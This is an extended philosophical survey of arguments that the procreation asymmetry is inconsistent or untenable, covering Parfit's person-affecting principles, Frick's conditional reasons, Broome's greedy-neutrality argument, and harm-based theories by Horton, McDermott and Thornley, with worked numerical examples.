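# Arguments that the procreation asymmetry is inconsistent or untenable

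## The asymmetry and Parfit's objection to its best explanation

The procreation asymmetry is the view that there is a moral reason not to create a miserable person, but no moral reason to create a person just because they would be happy. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will ever live and how many people there will be. In a happy life, or a life worth living, the good things outweigh the bad for the person living it, and in a miserable life the reverse is true. Many people find both halves of the view obvious. Philosophers have tried since the late 1960s to explain how both could be true, and some have concluded that the view is false.

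In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) illustrated each half of the asymmetry with a case. In the first, a woman knows that any child she has will never develop, will live only a few years, and will suffer pain that nobody can wholly relieve. It would be wrong for her to conceive this Wretched Child, mostly because of what the child's own life would be like. In the second, a couple could have a child whose life would be well worth living, without making themselves or anyone else worse off. Many people think the couple have no moral reason to have this Happy Child.

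Jan Narveson first discussed this pair of judgements in 1967. He summed up the attitude behind them in the slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", which Carlsmith (2021) quotes in order to disagree with it in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan (2009) recalls coining the name "the Asymmetry" in 1981, in a first published paper which argued that the view is compelling but extraordinarily hard to justify. McMahan still thought so 27 years later.

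Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, distinguishes two versions of the asymmetry, one about reasons and one about outcomes. The claim about reasons is the one above. The claim about outcomes is that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy life does not make it better. Someone could accept the first and reject the second by holding that a world with one more happy person is better but that nobody has a moral reason to bring it about. The distinction matters because Parfit's principles link the two claims, whereas John Broome's later argument against the "intuition of neutrality" concerns only the value of outcomes.

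How widely people share the intuition is disputed. In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) asked American online participants about a couple deciding whether to have a third child. Nearly three-quarters counted the child's future happiness as a moral reason to have it, and only about one in seven gave answers that fit the asymmetry. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objected that the questions conflated several things, since news that the child would be happy might merely remove the couple's worries, or weaken their reasons against having it, without being a reason in favour. Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, answered that an intuition that takes so much philosophical care to isolate is hardly pre-theoretical. The exchange did not settle how many people share the intuition, but a defender of the asymmetry would be unwise to rely on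 the intuition alone.

### The charge of inconsistency

The simplest argument that the two halves of the asymmetry are inconsistent concerns whose wellbeing matters. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, presents it as a dilemma before trying to escape it. Whether only actual people matter morally or possible people matter as well, the answer supports one half of the asymmetry and undermines the other. If only actual people matter (those who have lived, live now or will live), the Happy Child's happiness gives nobody a reason to create the child, who is merely possible until somebody does. But the Wretched Child is also merely possible at that stage, so the same reasoning removes the reason not to create a miserable person. If possible people matter as well, the Wretched Child's misery counts against creation, but the Happy Child's happiness seems to count in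 favour of it.

The second horn also needs the premise, which Earl states first, that we have moral reasons to promote the welfare of everyone who matters. A defender of the asymmetry can reject this premise or deny that promoting someone's welfare includes giving them a life. Aaron (2022) points out in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* that the two halves do not logically contradict each other, and that anyone can write down a consistent principle that does little more than restate them. The complaint is instead that nobody has given a good reason to believe such a principle.

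Earl's own solution is to narrow the word "create". Suppose Anjali knows that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, because she wants to experience discovering that she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester, as she had always intended. Whatever else is wrong with this, nobody is ever at serious risk of living a miserable life. Earl infers that the reason to avoid creating misery is a reason not to *finish* creating a miserable person, while the other half of the asymmetry says that there is no reason to *begin* creating a happy one. Both claims are compatible with the view that only actual people matter, because when the question of finishing arises, there is, or soon will be, an actual person to protect.

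Earl also discusses an example that is a problem for the revised principle. A dying scientist can switch on a machine that will join a sperm and an egg, gestate the embryo and deliver a baby whose life will be miserable. When the scientist chooses, there is no one whom the scientist could finish creating, so the principle gives no reason to leave the machine off. Earl accepts this implication in a very improbable case for the sake of consistency, and adds that the scientist's act may be wrong on other grounds, for instance because it adds needless suffering to the universe.

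The revised view seems to have a more serious problem. In the Wretched Child, the woman is deciding whether to conceive, and on this view she has a reason to end her pregnancy later but no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid starting it. If the suffering added to the universe gives her a reason not to conceive, the original puzzle returns, because we must then explain why the happiness added by a happy child would not give her a reason to conceive.

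McMahan raises a similar puzzle about the good and bad things within a single life. Every life contains illness, disappointment and grief. If these count against creating a person and the good things count for nothing, then having even a very happy child needs a special justification, which almost nobody who holds the asymmetry believes. So the good things must be able to cancel the bad ones, but never give a reason to have the child, however much they outweigh the bad. McMahan finds this combination "strikingly ad hoc". Frick replies that some considerations do weaken the reasons against an act without favouring it. This shows that the combination is possible, but not why happiness should only cancel reasons against procreation when everywhere else it also gives reasons in favour of an act.

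The familiar belief that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them supports only a weaker version of the asymmetry. McMahan grants for the sake of argument that creating a miserable person harms that person, and that not creating a happy person is a peculiar way of withholding a benefit. Even then, the belief implies only that reasons to benefit people are weaker than reasons to avoid harming them, not that they are absent. This gives a "Weak Asymmetry", on which the Happy Child's happiness counts for something, but less than the Wretched Child's misery. Frick, who defends the full asymmetry, agrees that the belief cannot explain it. People think they have strong reasons to make existing people happy, so giving benefits less weight in general cannot explain why there should be no reason to provide a benefit when it is a new life.

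### The Narrow Principle

Parfit begins with person-affecting views, on which the ethics of wellbeing rests only on what is good or bad for particular people. Narveson held such a view and also claimed that nobody benefits from coming into existence. Together, these claims easily explain why the couple need not have the Happy Child, but they make it hard to explain why having the Wretched Child is wrong, because if existence cannot be good for anyone, it presumably cannot be bad for anyone either. The wrongness would then have to come from the suffering itself, under a principle that we ought not to increase total suffering. In an endnote, Parfit doubts that anyone can comfortably accept that principle while rejecting the corresponding principle about happiness, which gives the couple a reason to have the Happy Child.

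The endnote contains a better proposal, which implies both halves of the asymmetry. It assumes that coming into existence can be good or bad for a person, even though it cannot be better or worse for them than never existing, since a person who never exists is not there to be worse off. It adds what Parfit calls the Narrow Principle: other things being equal, outcome X is worse than outcome Y if X would be either worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in X. On this view, having the Wretched Child is wrong because it is bad for someone who will exist, but there is nothing wrong with failing to have the Happy Child, since that is bad for nobody who will ever exist.

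The philosopher James Sterba objected that the principle merely restates the asymmetry. Parfit answered that the principle has independent support from theories such as T. M. Scanlon's, on which an act is wrong only if someone has a complaint against it that the agent cannot answer. A child who never exists has no complaints. Parfit judged the principle the best explanation of the asymmetry but gave three arguments for rejecting it.

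The first is the non-identity problem. A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited some years, she would have had a different child, with a better life. The child she has exists only because of her decision, and its life is worth living, so the decision was neither bad nor worse for that child. The same reasoning applies if we choose to deplete the world's resources. The people who live with the consequences much later would never have existed if we had conserved those resources. Their lives are worth living, and they have no cause to regret our choice. The Narrow Principle therefore implies that we have no reason of beneficence to conserve resources, and that the girl has no such reason to wait. Parfit thinks both reasons clearly exist.

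The second argument concerns very large populations. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing. Suppose world A has ten billion people with superb lives, each with a value of 100, so the sum is 1,000 billion. In world Z, each life has a value of 1 and is barely worth living, but the sum is greater than A's if Z has more than 1,000 billion people. The total view therefore implies that some such Z is better than A, which Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. The Narrow Principle does not imply this, but it does imply that Z is no worse than A, which is part of what most people find hard to believe about the Repugnant Conclusion. It has this implication because Z is neither bad for the people in it nor worse for them than A, where they would not exist.

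The third argument is that the Narrow Principle contradicts itself. In one outcome, Jack exists with a life much worse than nothing and Jill never exists. In the other, Jill has such a life and Jack never exists. The first outcome is bad for Jack and no better for Jill, so by the principle it is worse than the second. By the same reasoning, the second is worse than the first.

A defender might try to avoid this by using the principle only to judge acts, not to rank outcomes. Frick considers an agent choosing between creating a person who would suffer for 25 years and creating another who would suffer for 50. The agent should plainly create the first, but Frick shows that, under this version of the principle, whichever choice the agent makes is wrong and the alternative is right. This version avoids the formal contradiction, but it can't guide anyone who has yet to choose.

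### What the Wide Principles change

Parfit next considers two principles that keep the person-affecting form but compare different people's benefits across outcomes. On the Wide Total Principle, the better outcome gives the people who live in it the greater total benefit, counting a life worth living as a benefit to the person who has it. On the Wide Average Principle, the better outcome gives them the greater benefit per person. Either principle explains why the girl should wait, even if having a child now would make nobody worse off. Having a child now would benefit that child, but having a child later would benefit the later child more.

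On this solution, existence counts as a benefit, and forgone benefits count even when nobody exists to miss them. The Wide Total Principle therefore gives the couple a reason to have the Happy Child, which the asymmetry denies. It also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, since the people in Z together receive the greater total benefit. Parfit adds that a person-affecting version of the total view is harder to dismiss than the impersonal one, because its claim is that people should benefit more, so one can no longer object that it treats them as containers for happiness.

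The Wide Average Principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but, according to Parfit, only partly explains the asymmetry. The couple would still have a reason to have a Happy Child who would raise the average. A more serious problem is that averages can be badly misleading about misery. In discussing a different theory, Parfit imagines two Hells. In the first, ten people suffer agony for fifty years. In the second, ten million people suffer equal agony for fifty years less a day. The average is slightly less bad in the second Hell, even though that Hell is far worse.

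Parfit argues that the Narrow Principle cannot be the whole of beneficence, because it would then leave no moral reason to prefer the better-off child in non-identity cases, and he thinks there is such a reason. This refutes one explanation of the asymmetry, but it does not show that the asymmetry is false or that no other explanation could succeed. The premises can also be disputed. Aaron notes that Joe Horton accepts that his own theory gives no reason to create the happier of two happy people. Someone could also keep the Narrow Principle for choices about whether to add people and adopt a separate rule for choices about which people to add. But the second rule seems ad hoc. If a happier child's extra happiness is a reason to have that child instead of another, it is odd that the child's whole happiness is no reason to have the child at all.

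In *A Reply to Sterba*, Parfit (1987) denied ever having claimed to explain the asymmetry, and repeated that we must abandon the premise that an act cannot be wrong if it is bad for no one. Sterba had concluded that the only option left was to give up the asymmetry and look for a symmetrical view. Parfit asked "Why give up so easily?" and urged anyone who found the asymmetry plausible to look for another explanation. Parfit (2017) later favoured wide principles on which a life worth living benefits the person who receives it.

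### Reasons that depend on existence

Frick makes the most ambitious attempt to find that other explanation. Frick argues that earlier theories all tried to limit *whose* wellbeing counts, whether to people alive now, people who will exist whatever we choose, or people who will exist given what we actually choose. Such limits help with the Happy Child but fail in non-identity cases, because the possible people they leave out include the child who would have been better off. Frick proposes to change *how* wellbeing counts. The total view treats wellbeing as something to promote, so making an existing person happier and making a new happy person are two ways of doing the same thing. We don't think about justice that way, since we should treat each other justly, but it would be absurd to have children so that there could be more just dealings in the world. Frick suggests that wellbeing matters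 because people matter, and so our reasons to give a person wellbeing depend on that person's existing.

Frick models the asymmetry on promises. I have a reason not to make a promise that I will break, but no reason to make one merely because I would keep it. As Aaron explains, the claim "if I create a person, then I have a reason to make that person happy" implies nothing about whether to create anyone. Frick relies instead on a reason with a wider scope, a reason to make it the case that, if I create a person, that person is happy. I can satisfy this conditional equally well by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and I violate it only by creating a person who is not happy. If a child would inevitably be miserable, I can satisfy it only by not having the child. This explains both why I have a reason not to create a miserable person and why I have no reason to create a person merely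 because they would be happy.

For non-identity cases, Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, adds a requirement about selection. If I am going to make one of two promises, I should make the one I would keep more fully, even though I had no reason to make either. Frick can likewise hold that a woman who is going to have a child has a reason to have the happier one, though she had no reason to have any.

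Aaron argues that the analogies with promises and justice fail to do two things a good theory of the asymmetry should do: explain non-identity cases without a special-purpose addition, and offer some evidence, beyond the intuition itself, that reasons to procreate are asymmetric. The second failure arises because a totalist can agree that a kept promise adds nothing to the world that would justify making it, and still believe that a happy life adds something very good for the person who lives it. The comparison with promises helps only if wellbeing resembles promise-keeping in the relevant way, which is the point in dispute. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a utilitarian can agree that wellbeing matters because people do, and can add that this is why it is worth giving someone a life.

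Even if these objections succeed, Frick has shown that a single consistent theory can include both the asymmetry and the common judgement about non-identity. But it remains doubtful whether the theory gives anyone who lacks the intuition a reason to adopt it.

Aaron (2023) has since offered a different theory in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. Aaron argues that there are moral reasons to prevent what is bad but none to promote what is good, and aims to account for non-identity cases on the same basis. Both halves of the asymmetry follow directly, but the theory has difficulty with people who already exist. As Aaron noted in the earlier paper, most of us think there is a reason to turn an existing person's neutral life into a happy one. To keep this judgement, Aaron must treat that person's missing out on happiness as bad, and then explain why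 the same is not true when the happiness would have come with a new life.

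## Broome's argument that adding people cannot be neutral

In *Should We Value Population?*, John Broome (2005) argues that we have to give up the intuition of neutrality, though he finds it very attractive. According to this intuition, which many people would share, a world with an extra person is in itself neither better nor worse than the same world without that person. "In itself" sets aside effects on everyone else, such as the joy a child brings to its parents or the resources it uses.

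The intuition is close to the second half of the asymmetry, but it concerns the value of outcomes rather than our reasons for acting. It also has limits, since adding a life full of suffering makes the world worse, and some people think that adding an extremely good life makes it better. The neutral range consists of the levels of lifetime wellbeing in between, where adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome leaves open whether the range has an upper end.

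We rely on this intuition in practice. When a government makes roads safer, some of the people it saves go on to have children, and the total wellbeing of all their descendants will usually far exceed that of the people saved. Economists who estimate the value of road safety routinely leave the descendants out. Broome argues that scarce resources can't justify this omission, because existing people use resources too, and we are keen to keep them alive.

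### Why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good"

The following numbers are illustrative and not Broome's. Four people have lives at level 10, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. The neutral range runs from 2 to 8.

Suppose that a neutral addition leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding a fifth person at wellbeing level 7 is as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person at level 3. If two options are each as good as a third, they are as good as each other, so adding the person at 7 is as good as adding them at 3. But adding them at 7 is better, because the same five people exist either way, and level 7 is better for the fifth person and no worse for anyone else.

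So at most one level can be neutral in this sense. Adding a person above it would make the world better, and adding one below it would make the world worse.

### Greedy neutrality

A defender of the neutral range can reply that two outcomes may be incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving to fight for the Free French. Perhaps neither option was better, and slightly improving one would not have made it better than the other, as it would have if the two were equally good. If adding a person at 7 and adding them at 3 are both incommensurate with adding nobody, the first can still be better than the second.

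Broome's main argument is against this more careful version. Consider three outcomes:

| Outcome | Four existing people | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | never exists |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3 |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 8 | 7 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a person within the neutral range. C is better than B, because the fifth person gains 4 while the fourth loses only 2, and C is more equal. It follows that C is not worse than A. If A were better than C, then A would also be better than B by transitivity, which contradicts the first step.

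The fourth person is worse off in C than in A, which is bad, and C contains an extra person at 7, which is supposed to be neutral. Together, these changes should make C worse than A, but C is not worse. The neutral addition has cancelled the harm, which Broome calls greedy neutrality.

Greedy neutrality can cancel benefits as well. If we raise the fourth person from 10 to 11 and add a fifth at 3, the result is not better than A. Leaving the fourth person at 10 and adding the fifth at 7 would be better than that result, so if the result were better than A, this alternative would be too. But the alternative differs from A only by a neutral addition, so it is not better than A.

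Broome points out that this argument is a version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Parfit adds people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, and then makes everyone equally well off, at a level lower than the original people had but higher than the new average. The addition does not seem to make things worse, and the levelling seems to make them better. If "not worse" meant "at least as good", the final outcome would be better than the first, and repeating the steps would lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit suggested that the first two outcomes might be only roughly comparable. If so, it does not follow that the final outcome is better than the first, but it still follows that it is no worse.

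Greediness counts against the neutral range but does not make it inconsistent. For any level *v* in the range, we can subtract *v* from each person's wellbeing and add up the results. One outcome then counts as at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as great for every *v* from 2 to 8. C's sum exceeds A's by 5 − *v*, so C's sum is greater when *v* is below 5 and A's is greater when *v* is above 5. Neither outcome is therefore better. The ranking is still transitive, though it does not rank every pair of outcomes. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study rankings of this kind in *The structure of critical sets*.

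The defender faces a contradiction only if they also claim that a harm plus a neutral addition is always bad. That would make A better than C and therefore better than B. In a review of Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, Cullity constructs a case in which the same claim leads to a contradiction without any premise about weighing one person's loss against another's gain. So anyone who wants both a neutral range and transitivity has to accept greediness.

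### The climate example

Broome's reason for finding this implication unacceptable is practical. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics* (2022), Broome cites estimates by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that imply around 7 million deaths from climate change in 2100 if the world does little to limit it, and around 1.5 million if the world makes moderately strenuous efforts. Climate change will also alter how many people ever live, because people who die young will not have the children they would have had, and vast migrations will affect population size. Broome expects this change to be large, since no mechanism seems to bring a population back to its earlier path, but doesn't predict whether the total will rise or fall.

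If the neutral range is greedy, we can't ignore this change and conclude that climate change is bad because it kills people, as the intuition of neutrality was supposed to let us do. Suppose that climate change lowers the lifetime wellbeing of 50 million people from 10 to 8, a total loss of 100 million. By the summing rule above, the outcome is no longer worse if more than 20 million extra people live at 7, since each of them adds 5 when *v* is 2. It is also no longer worse if more than 100 million people who would have lived at 7 never exist, since each absence counts as a gain of 1 when *v* is 8. Broome finds it absurd that climate change would probably be "not bad, but neutral" for such reasons, and concludes that there is at most one neutral level.

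If that is right, adding a person almost always makes the world better or worse. This also affects whether human extinction would be a loss. Anyone who still holds that adding happy people never makes the world better must then say that it almost always makes the world worse.

Broome admits that giving up the intuition does not restore the confident judgement about climate change. If additions have value, the effect on population might be good enough to outweigh all the deaths. Broome also does not think we can avoid this problem by giving less weight to wellbeing the later it occurs. Any discount rate high enough to help would imply that the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War.

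### Broome's own view is greedy too

*Weighing Lives* (2004) gives a longer version of the argument and adds two objections to treating neutrality as incommensurateness. Rabinowicz (2009) explains and then answers both in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*.

One objection is that the appeal to incommensurateness is ad hoc. Sartre's student faced a conflict between different values, love and patriotism. When we add a person and change nothing else, no such conflict is apparent, because one outcome contains more of whatever value people have.

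The other objection concerns vagueness. The neutral range surely has blurred edges, so at some levels near 8 it is unclear whether adding a person improves the world. But adding a person at those levels clearly does not make the world worse, since even adding one at 5 does not. Broome holds that this combination is impossible, because if it is unclear whether X is better than Y, it must also be unclear whether Y is better than X. It would follow that no level lies definitely within the range.

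Rabinowicz answers with a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good except that one has greater rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether the more skilful speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that the other is not. Broome acknowledged the strength of this criticism in a late footnote to the book. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, also rejects the vagueness objection, but does not reject the charge that the neutral range is ad hoc.

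Broome's own theory in *Weighing Lives* has a single neutral level. The value of an outcome is the sum of the amounts by which people's lifetime wellbeing exceeds that level, with a negative amount for anyone below it. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome sets the level above that of a life that is neutral for the person living it. But Broome thinks the level's exact location is vague.

This theory is greedy as well. If the neutral level could be anywhere from 2 to 8, C exceeds A by 5 − *v*, as before. The only difference is that it is indeterminate whether C is better than A, whereas on a neutral range neither is better. Broome accepts this but replies that a vague level, unlike a neutral range, is not meant to capture neutrality, so its greediness does not conflict with what the theory claims.

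According to Cullity, Broome settles for the least implausible compromise between a wide and a narrow zone of vagueness. A wide zone softens the Repugnant Conclusion and its negative counterpart, that any number of people in atrocious suffering is better than some larger number living just below the neutral level, while a narrow zone limits the greediness. Broome's list of publications (2023) summarises later work in which he argues that incommensurateness in general is just vagueness.

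This weakens the climate example. On Broome's view, it may be indeterminate whether climate change is bad overall, and Rabinowicz asks why that should be easier to believe than the claim that climate change is neither good nor bad. Broome agrees that the two views make choosing about equally hard. The example shows that a neutral range would not let us ignore population when we evaluate a policy, but it gives little reason to prefer a vague neutral level to a neutral range.

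### Can a defender accept greediness?

Rabinowicz traces Broome's objection to an ambiguity. A "neutral" change can mean one that leaves the world's value the same or one that makes the world neither better nor worse. If adding a person left the world's value the same, it could not cancel a harm. But on Rabinowicz's view, the new world is incommensurate with the old one, so its value has not stayed the same, and there is no reason to expect that the addition won't affect how other changes add up.

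I find this reply hard to fault as a point of logic, but it gives up much of what made the intuition attractive.

 Its appeal was that we could leave extra people out of account when judging a policy, and on Rabinowicz's view we cannot.

Rabinowicz answers the charge that incommensurateness is ad hoc with an account of value in terms of preference. One outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it. Two outcomes are on a par, which is one way of being incommensurate, if it is permissible to prefer either. Each level in the neutral range corresponds to a permissible way of ranking worlds, so someone who sets the threshold at 4 may prefer C to A, and someone who sets it at 6 may prefer A to C. A and C can therefore be incommensurate without any conflict of values. Broome objected that opposite preferences may be permissible in matters of taste but hardly in moral matters. Nebel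 adds that when two things are on a par, each should be better than the other in some respect, but adding a good life does not seem to make an outcome worse in any respect. Scoring lower relative to some threshold does not make an outcome worse in any respect, just as a pundit's low opinion does not make someone a worse president.

Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends a different version, on which parity is rough equality. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal may be on a par, so that a slightly better French meal would still not be better than the Italian one, though a much better one would. Qizilbash suggests that adding people whose lives are merely satisfactory is on a par with adding nobody, while adding flourishing people makes the world better. This explains why small differences in wellbeing might not matter. Broome objected that it makes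 the neutral range too narrow, since most people think the range is wide. Qizilbash answers that many different lives count as merely satisfactory, and that the view could be loosened to widen the range.

On greediness, Qizilbash agrees with Rabinowicz that the core intuition concerns only additions that affect nobody else, and so does not imply that additions never cancel harms. Qizilbash also reports an earlier hunch that an addition on a par with the status quo cannot justify a significant sacrifice of other values. The proof above makes that hunch hard to defend. If outcomes A, B and C are copied ten million times, then in the move from B to C ten million existing people each lose 2 and ten million added people each gain 4. If C is better than B in the small case, it is hard to deny that C is also better in the large case, which would mean that the large harm is cancelled too.

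### Thornley's objections to neutral ranges

Thornley, in *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that greediness is much worse than Broome's example suggests. Suppose that a life at 3 contains some happiness and no suffering, and that we add seventeen such lives to the four people at 10. By the summing rule, the result is not better than a world containing only four people at −10, whose lives are awful, because when *v* is 8, the happy world scores −77 and the awful one −72. Moving the range does not solve the problem, because wherever it lies, either lives with nothing bad in them can prevent a wonderful population from being better than an awful one, or lives with nothing good in them can prevent an awful population from being worse than a wonderful one.

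Rabinowicz's distinction between two senses of "neutral" does not help here, because the conclusion is hard to believe whatever we call the added lives. But the conclusion depends on more than Broome's three-outcome argument. Thornley also assumes that a life contributes the same value whichever population it joins, and that enough lives of one kind can outweigh any number of another. A defender of neutral ranges could reject either assumption, but would then need a different rule for comparing populations.

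The position of the range also causes problems. If its lower end is at 2, a life at 1 is worth living but makes the world worse, so adding one person at −1 is better than adding ten people at 1. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Lowering the lower end to 0 avoids it, but Nebel points out that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is then no worse than a population of excellent lives.

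Thornley's last objection is that neutral ranges put incommensurateness in the wrong place. When two populations are the same size, subtracting *v* from every life does not change which has the greater sum, so one must be at least as good as the other. Yet a turbulent life of extreme highs and lows seems incommensurate with a drab one of "Muzak and potatoes", and slightly improving the drab life by adding ketchup does not settle the comparison.

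Thornley therefore proposes that the imprecision lies in how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. A life with plenty of both may be neither good nor bad, and adding it may make the world neither better nor worse. This supplies the conflict of values that Broome found missing, and it limits greediness, since only lives that contain something good can cancel what is bad. But it does little to help defenders of the asymmetry who also hold that happy lives add no value, because on Thornley's view adding a life with happiness and no suffering always makes the world better.

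### Value and responsibility

Both of Broome's articles end by conceding that a couple may have no moral responsibility to have a child even if doing so would make the world better. Perhaps the intuition of neutrality was always partly about responsibility, and it might survive as a claim about responsibility alone. Broome suggests the same might hold on a large scale, so that we could be entitled to ignore the effect of climate change on population even if that effect is very good or very bad.

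The concession means that Broome's argument does not refute the asymmetry, which is a claim about reasons. To refute it, the argument would need the further premise that we have a moral reason to make the world better, and Broome deliberately sets aside the connection between goodness and what we ought to do. But the concession does not establish the asymmetry either. A couple might do nothing wrong by remaining childless because the burdens on them outweigh a real reason to have a happy child, whereas according to the asymmetry they have no such reason.

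## Cycles, and permissions that depend on the other options

The asymmetry concerns a simple choice between having a child and having none. A theory that explains it must also cover choices among several options and choices that affect people who will exist anyway. Many proposed explanations have problems in these cases.

Suppose we compare two outcomes by looking only at the people who would exist in both. This fits the thought that a happy person who never exists misses out on nothing. With three outcomes, however, the rule can produce a cycle, as in this illustration:

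| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | never exists |
| Option 2 | never exists | 2 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 1 | never exists | 2 |

Only Bob exists in both options 1 and 2, and he is better off in 2. Only Cat exists in both options 2 and 3, and she is better off in 3. Only Ann exists in both options 3 and 1, and she is better off in 1. So 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and 1 beats 3, which violates transitivity. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) gives a case with the same structure, in which two of Tom, Dick and Harry exist in each outcome, one living to 60 and the other to 80.

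Parfit warns that, on such a view, a series of changes for the better could together make the world worse. Suppose we follow option 3 with a variant of option 1 in which Ann is at 1.5 and Bob at 0.5. By the rule, this variant beats option 3, which beats option 2, which beats option 1. Yet the variant is worse than option 1 for both Ann and Bob.

The cycle remains even if new lives get some weight, as long as they get less than gains to people who exist either way. Option 2 gives Bob 1 more than option 1 does, but it has Cat at 1 instead of Ann at 2. If the difference between Cat's life and Ann's counts even slightly less than Bob's gain, option 2 is still better. The other two comparisons work the same way.

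Another of Parfit's cases is a problem for the rule even without a cycle. In the first outcome Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50, in the second Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25, and in the third Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10. According to the rule, Kate's extra ten years make the second outcome better than the first, and Ruth's extra five make the third better than the second, although the total years of life fall from 120 to 85 to 40. Someone who rejects transitivity need not conclude that the third outcome is better than the first, but each of the two comparisons is still hard to believe.

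These cases count heavily against comparing outcomes only by the people they share. They don't refute the asymmetry, because it doesn't cover choices between different groups of the same size. A defender could agree with Parfit that outcomes like options 1, 2 and 3 are equally good and still deny that there is any reason to add a happy person.

### Judging each option against the whole set

The usual way to avoid the cycle is to judge each option against all the other available options. If only options 1 and 2 are available, Bob has a complaint against option 1 and nobody has one against option 2, so we should choose option 2. If all three are available, each leaves one person worse off by 1 than they could have been, so we may choose any of them.

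Larry Temkin proposed something similar about the goodness of outcomes. Parfit replied that the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on what else we could bring about, but that the rightness of an act can. If you can either save a stranger at great risk to yourself or do nothing, both are permissible. If you had a third option of saving two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to save only one, though still permissible to save nobody. Philosophers call this option-set dependence, meaning that whether one option is permitted over another depends on which other options are available.

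So a cycle in pairwise comparisons does not make a theory of right action incoherent. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population paradoxes without transitivity*, cautions against assuming that impossibility results about goodness carry over directly to theories of what we ought to do. But the rescue case has an obvious explanation. Once you have decided to take the risk, it no longer excuses you from saving the second stranger. A defender of the asymmetry needs an equally good explanation whenever a new option changes what we may do.

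### Harm and improvable lives

Many defenders explain the asymmetry in terms of harm. A person suffers comparative harm if another available option would have made them better off, and existential harm if their life is bad and they would not have existed under another available option. Having the Wretched Child causes that child existential harm, while not having the Happy Child harms nobody.

On the simplest theory of this kind, we should minimize total harm. Thomas (2022), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, calls this the best-known approach to the asymmetry. A person is harmed to the extent that their life is worse than the best life any option would give them. If the only way to spare them a bad life is not to create them, the comparison is with zero instead.

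A case from Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, shows what goes wrong. The numbers are those of Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*:

| Option | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne alone | 1 | never exists | 9 |
| Both happy | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Anne sacrificed | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Bob's life is 990 worse under "both happy" than it would have been if we had sacrificed Anne, so minimizing total harm requires us to choose "Anne alone". If we could not sacrifice Anne, "both happy" would harm nobody, and the same theory would require it. The availability of an option that nobody should choose therefore makes it wrong to give two people good lives, and obligatory to leave Anne worse off and not create Bob.

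Bob's life under "both happy" is improvable, meaning that another available option would have given him a better life. Improvable-life avoidance is the implication that we must leave someone out of existence merely to avoid giving them a good but improvable life. Joe Horton calls Bob's supposed objection "backfiring" because acting on it would deprive Bob of a life he would have been glad to have.

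McDermott (2019), in *Harms and Objections*, repairs the theory by limiting who can object. A person can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative would be better for them and result in less total harm. Bob cannot object to "both happy", because the only option better for him results in more harm. Anne cannot object to "Anne alone" either, because the only option better for her, "both happy", results in 990 units of harm instead of 9. McDermott's theory therefore permits both options, although "both happy" is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life.

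On Horton's theory, only "both happy" is permissible, which is more plausible. Roughly, a person who exists and has not consented can reasonably object to an act if some alternative (1) is better for that person, (2) gives the people who now exist more total wellbeing, (3) gives the people who would exist under it a greater total than those who now exist have, and (4) is one that nobody can reasonably object to. Bob's objection to "both happy" fails because sacrificing Anne would lower the total from 20 to −1,000. Anne's objection to "Anne alone" succeeds.

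### Thornley's objections to Horton and Podgorski

*The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* (Thornley 2023) shows that the problem returns in other cases. Suppose we can create Amy alone at 1, Amy and Bobby both at 49, or Bobby alone at 100. If we create both, Bobby can object that he could have had 100, which also exceeds the total of 98 that he and Amy have. His objection is reasonable because nobody could object to our creating Bobby alone. Amy cannot object to being created alone at 1, because the only option better for her is creating both, to which Bobby can object. Horton's theory therefore permits us to create Amy at 1 but forbids us to give both of them 49. The same result holds for any number larger than 49, as long as Bobby alone would have more than twice that number.

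Horton had defended a milder version of this verdict by comparing it with a choice between creating nobody, creating Amy at 1 and creating Amy at 100. It is permissible to create nobody and wrong to create Amy at 1, even though Amy would be no worse off than if she had never existed. So an act can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody than a permissible alternative. Thornley replies that this does not make the verdict about Amy and Bobby acceptable. Thornley's case is also much harder than Horton's comparison, because in Thornley's case Amy exists in both options and is much better off at 49 than at 1.

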